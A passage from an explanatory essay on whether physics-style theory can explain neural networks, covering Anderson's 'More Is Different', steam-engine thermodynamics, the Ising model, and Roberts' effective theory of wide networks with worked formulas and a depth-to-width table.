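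The comparison with weather is less helpful than it looks. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because they have a good effective theory, the equations for the motion of air, which physicists can derive from the behaviour of molecules. Modern forecasts depend on these equations. Before computers could solve them, forecasters relied much more on comparing the day's map with earlier maps, and their forecasts were far worse. Psychologists have no such theory, and they can't guarantee what a particular person will do.

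Interpretability researchers also disagree about what the field has achieved. Hendrycks and Hiscott call its returns "roughly nonexistent", but Potts lists several improvements it has led to. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysing image networks to find a better classifier. The discovery of induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better designs for another type of network.

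One reader replied to the essay with results from a small Llama model fine-tuned on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Of 15 features that fine-tuning had produced in one layer, 13 had almost no effect when the reader's team removed them. The team then grouped features that tended to be active together, and three of the five groups had two to seven times the effect of the strongest single feature. A group might have more effect just because it contains more features, and nobody appears to have reviewed the work. The reply is still sensible because the team used a mechanistic tool to find the kind of pattern that Hendrycks and Hiscott want people to study.

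### "More Is Different"

The physicist Philip Anderson gave the classic argument for studying large systems on their own terms in his 1972 *Science* essay "More Is Different". He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that this allows people to work out from those laws what the world is like.

One of Anderson's examples was the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms below. The nitrogen passes through to the other side and back about 30 billion times a second, so on average the molecule has no top or bottom, as the symmetry of the underlying laws requires. Heavier pyramid-shaped molecules flip more slowly. A sugar molecule made by a living thing never turns into its mirror image in practice, so chemists have to treat its handedness as a fact about sugar, although the basic laws they use don't favor that form. Anderson concluded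 that each scale needs its own concepts.

Dirac complained that the equations of chemistry were too hard to solve. Anderson's point would hold even if someone solved them all, because a list of solutions isn't a concept. This helps explain why people can know every weight in a network without understanding it. The same is true of ordinary software. Someone could know the state of every transistor in a computer running a payroll system and still not know what overtime is. But the system's programmers chose the concept of overtime and wrote it into the code, whereas researchers have to discover the concepts that make sense of a network.

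Anderson expected people to find such concepts, and some physicists expect the same for networks. *Designing an AI physicist* (Thaler, 2021) reports that as networks get wider and deeper, a few numbers seem enough to describe their behaviour, much as temperature and pressure describe a gas.

### Steam engines and magnets

The steam engine, Dean Ball's precedent for neural networks, had to wait a long time for its theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712. Sadi Carnot published his theory of the greatest possible efficiency of an engine in 1824, and physicists soon turned it into a formula:

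greatest efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold part) / (temperature of the hot part)

The temperatures are measured from absolute zero, so an engine with steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 20 °C can convert at most about 21 per cent of the heat it absorbs into work, whatever its design.

The example supports Ball's historical point and gives some reason to hope that a general theory of networks will follow the engineering. But Newcomen could explain what the piston and every valve in his engine did, even without a theory of heat engines. The developers of language models understand little of the mechanism and have little of the theory. A general theory may also not explain particular faults. Carnot's formula would not have helped anyone find a stuck valve. *Interpretability through two lenses* expresses hope for something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models, but such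 a law might reveal limits on every model without explaining why Llama put 9.11 above 9.9.

In *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists* (2020), Zdeborová compares the theory of deep learning to physics just before quantum mechanics, when experiments had produced results that no existing theory could explain. She says a theory has to cover the architecture, the training algorithm and the structure of the data together, because each depends on the others. In her view, the field had too many people who insisted on rigorous proofs or wanted only lower error rates, and too few who ran experiments just to understand what was happening.

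She argues that physicists are used to explaining things with models that leave out nearly everything. Her example is the Ising model of a magnet, in which each atom is an arrow that points up or down and tends to match its neighbours. At low temperatures most of the arrows line up, and above a certain temperature the heat scrambles them. The model explains why a magnet loses its magnetism when heated, but it includes nothing about iron and can't by itself predict that iron does so at about 770 °C. People who ask about a particular language model usually want to know a specific fact about it, comparable to that temperature for iron.

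Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, explains why physicists can describe systems with so little detail. If any group of 100 particles could interact in its own way, a theory would need about 2¹⁰⁰ numbers (roughly 10³⁰). If only pairs interact, it needs 4,950. If the particles are in a line and affect only their neighbours, it needs about 100, and if the interaction is also the same everywhere, it needs one. The weights of a trained network don't simplify in this way, because each has its own value. Roberts notes that even with a complete map of the connections in someone's brain, the best way to learn how they would answer a question would be to ask them.

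### An effective theory of very wide networks

Roberts therefore looks for simplicity in the behaviour of many networks taken together. Consider a network with one middle layer of N neurons, before training has changed its random starting weights:

f(x) = (1/√N) [v₁ ReLU(w₁·x) + … + v_N ReLU(w_N·x)]

Here x is the input, a list of numbers. Each neuron has its own list of incoming weights w and another weight v that scales its contribution to the output. Each weight is a random draw from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

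Thousands of these networks, each with its own random weights, will give different outputs for the same input. Each output is a sum of N independent terms, so by the central limit theorem, the outputs form a bell curve, or Gaussian, when N is very large. The outputs for any set of inputs also follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and mathematicians call such a system a Gaussian process. Radford Neal described this limit in 1996, and others later extended it to networks with many layers.

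A Gaussian process is easy to work with because one number for each pair of inputs determines everything about it. For two inputs of length 1 with an angle θ between them, that number is

K(θ) = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / 2π

K is 0.5 when the inputs are identical and about 0.305 when they are 60 degrees apart. Suppose training changes only the outgoing weights v, until the network gives 1 for one input. For an input 60 degrees away, it will then give 0.305/0.5, or 0.61, on average. We can calculate this without running a network. If training changes all the weights, the formula for K is different, but we can still work it out before training begins.

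This theory is too simple, because in such a network the middle neurons hardly change during training. The network learns by combining random features it already has, so it could never develop a wheel detector. Real networks do learn features, and to describe them Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin borrowed a method from quantum field theory. Particles that don't interact have Gaussian statistics, and physicists describe weak interactions by adding a series of small corrections. They calculate the electron's magnetism this way in the quantum theory of electrons and light. For a network, the series is in powers of 1/N. The first correction allows for interactions among four neurons, and the next for interactions among six.

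Each extra layer adds to the corrections, so what matters is the ratio of depth to width. A simple case shows this. Suppose the network has L middle layers, with starting weights scaled so that signals neither grow nor fade on average. Excess kurtosis, a standard measure of how far a distribution is from a bell curve, is then 3[(1 + 5/N)ᴸ − 1], or about 15L/N when the ratio is small:

| Neurons per layer | Middle layers | Depth ÷ width | Excess kurtosis (0 for a bell curve) |
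|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | About 390 |

The second and third networks differ greatly in size but depart from the bell curve by the same amount. In the last one, signal size varies so much from one random start to another that many of the resulting networks would be useless.

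Roberts concludes that a network's ratio of depth to width should be well below one but above zero, so that it can learn features without becoming unstable. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and passes 4,096 numbers between them, a ratio of about 0.008, though Roberts and his co-authors developed the theory for simpler networks. The theory also shows how to set the starting weights so that signals don't shrink or grow too much as they pass through the layers. If each layer shrank signals by 10 per cent, only half a per cent of the original signal would remain after 50 layers. If each layer enlarged them by 10 per cent, they would grow more than a hundredfold.

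Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed in 2021 that even infinitely wide networks can learn features if the weights and learning rates are scaled differently. They and their colleagues then used this theory to choose training settings on a model with 40 million weights and apply them to one with 6.7 billion, which saved most of the computation that trial and error on the larger model would have taken.

None of this explains a particular trained model. The theory describes the average and spread of a large family of networks with different random starts, while an auditor has one network. Even the first correction requires about N⁴ numbers for N training examples, or a trillion numbers for 1,000 examples. The equations also represent the data only as similarities between inputs and leave out what the inputs are about, so they could help explain why Llama learned any features at all, but not why it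 learned one for Bible verses.

### Are networks natural enough?

In *On developing a mathematical theory of interpretability*, the mathematician Spencer Becker-Kahn asked whether researchers could build something like mathematical physics for neural networks. In physics, informal ideas grew into mathematical theories that made new predictions. He thought interpretability might need such a theory to work reliably on large models. But he worried that nature may be suited to mathematical description in a way that trained networks aren't, though he couldn't say how big a problem this was.

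A reader replied that the problem doesn't exist because there is nothing supernatural about neural networks. Becker-Kahn answered that he used "natural" to mean "not man-made". The reader then asked why being man-made should affect whether mathematics can describe something.

The reader was right about that, since steam engines are man-made and thermodynamics describes them very well. Becker-Kahn's worry still applies if we replace "natural" with the properties Roberts lists, such as interactions that involve few parts and are the same everywhere. People can investigate whether networks have enough structure of that kind.

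Roberts argues that the data must contain regularities that networks can use. If the right answers to new questions had no connection with the training examples, no network could do better than guessing, and trained networks do much better. But some of those regularities are accidents of history. For example, people in some countries write dates with the month first, and printers separate the chapter and verse in a Bible reference with a colon or a full stop. A mathematical theory of training might show how a network learns such conventions, but someone would still have to look at the text, or inside the network, to find out which ones it had learned.
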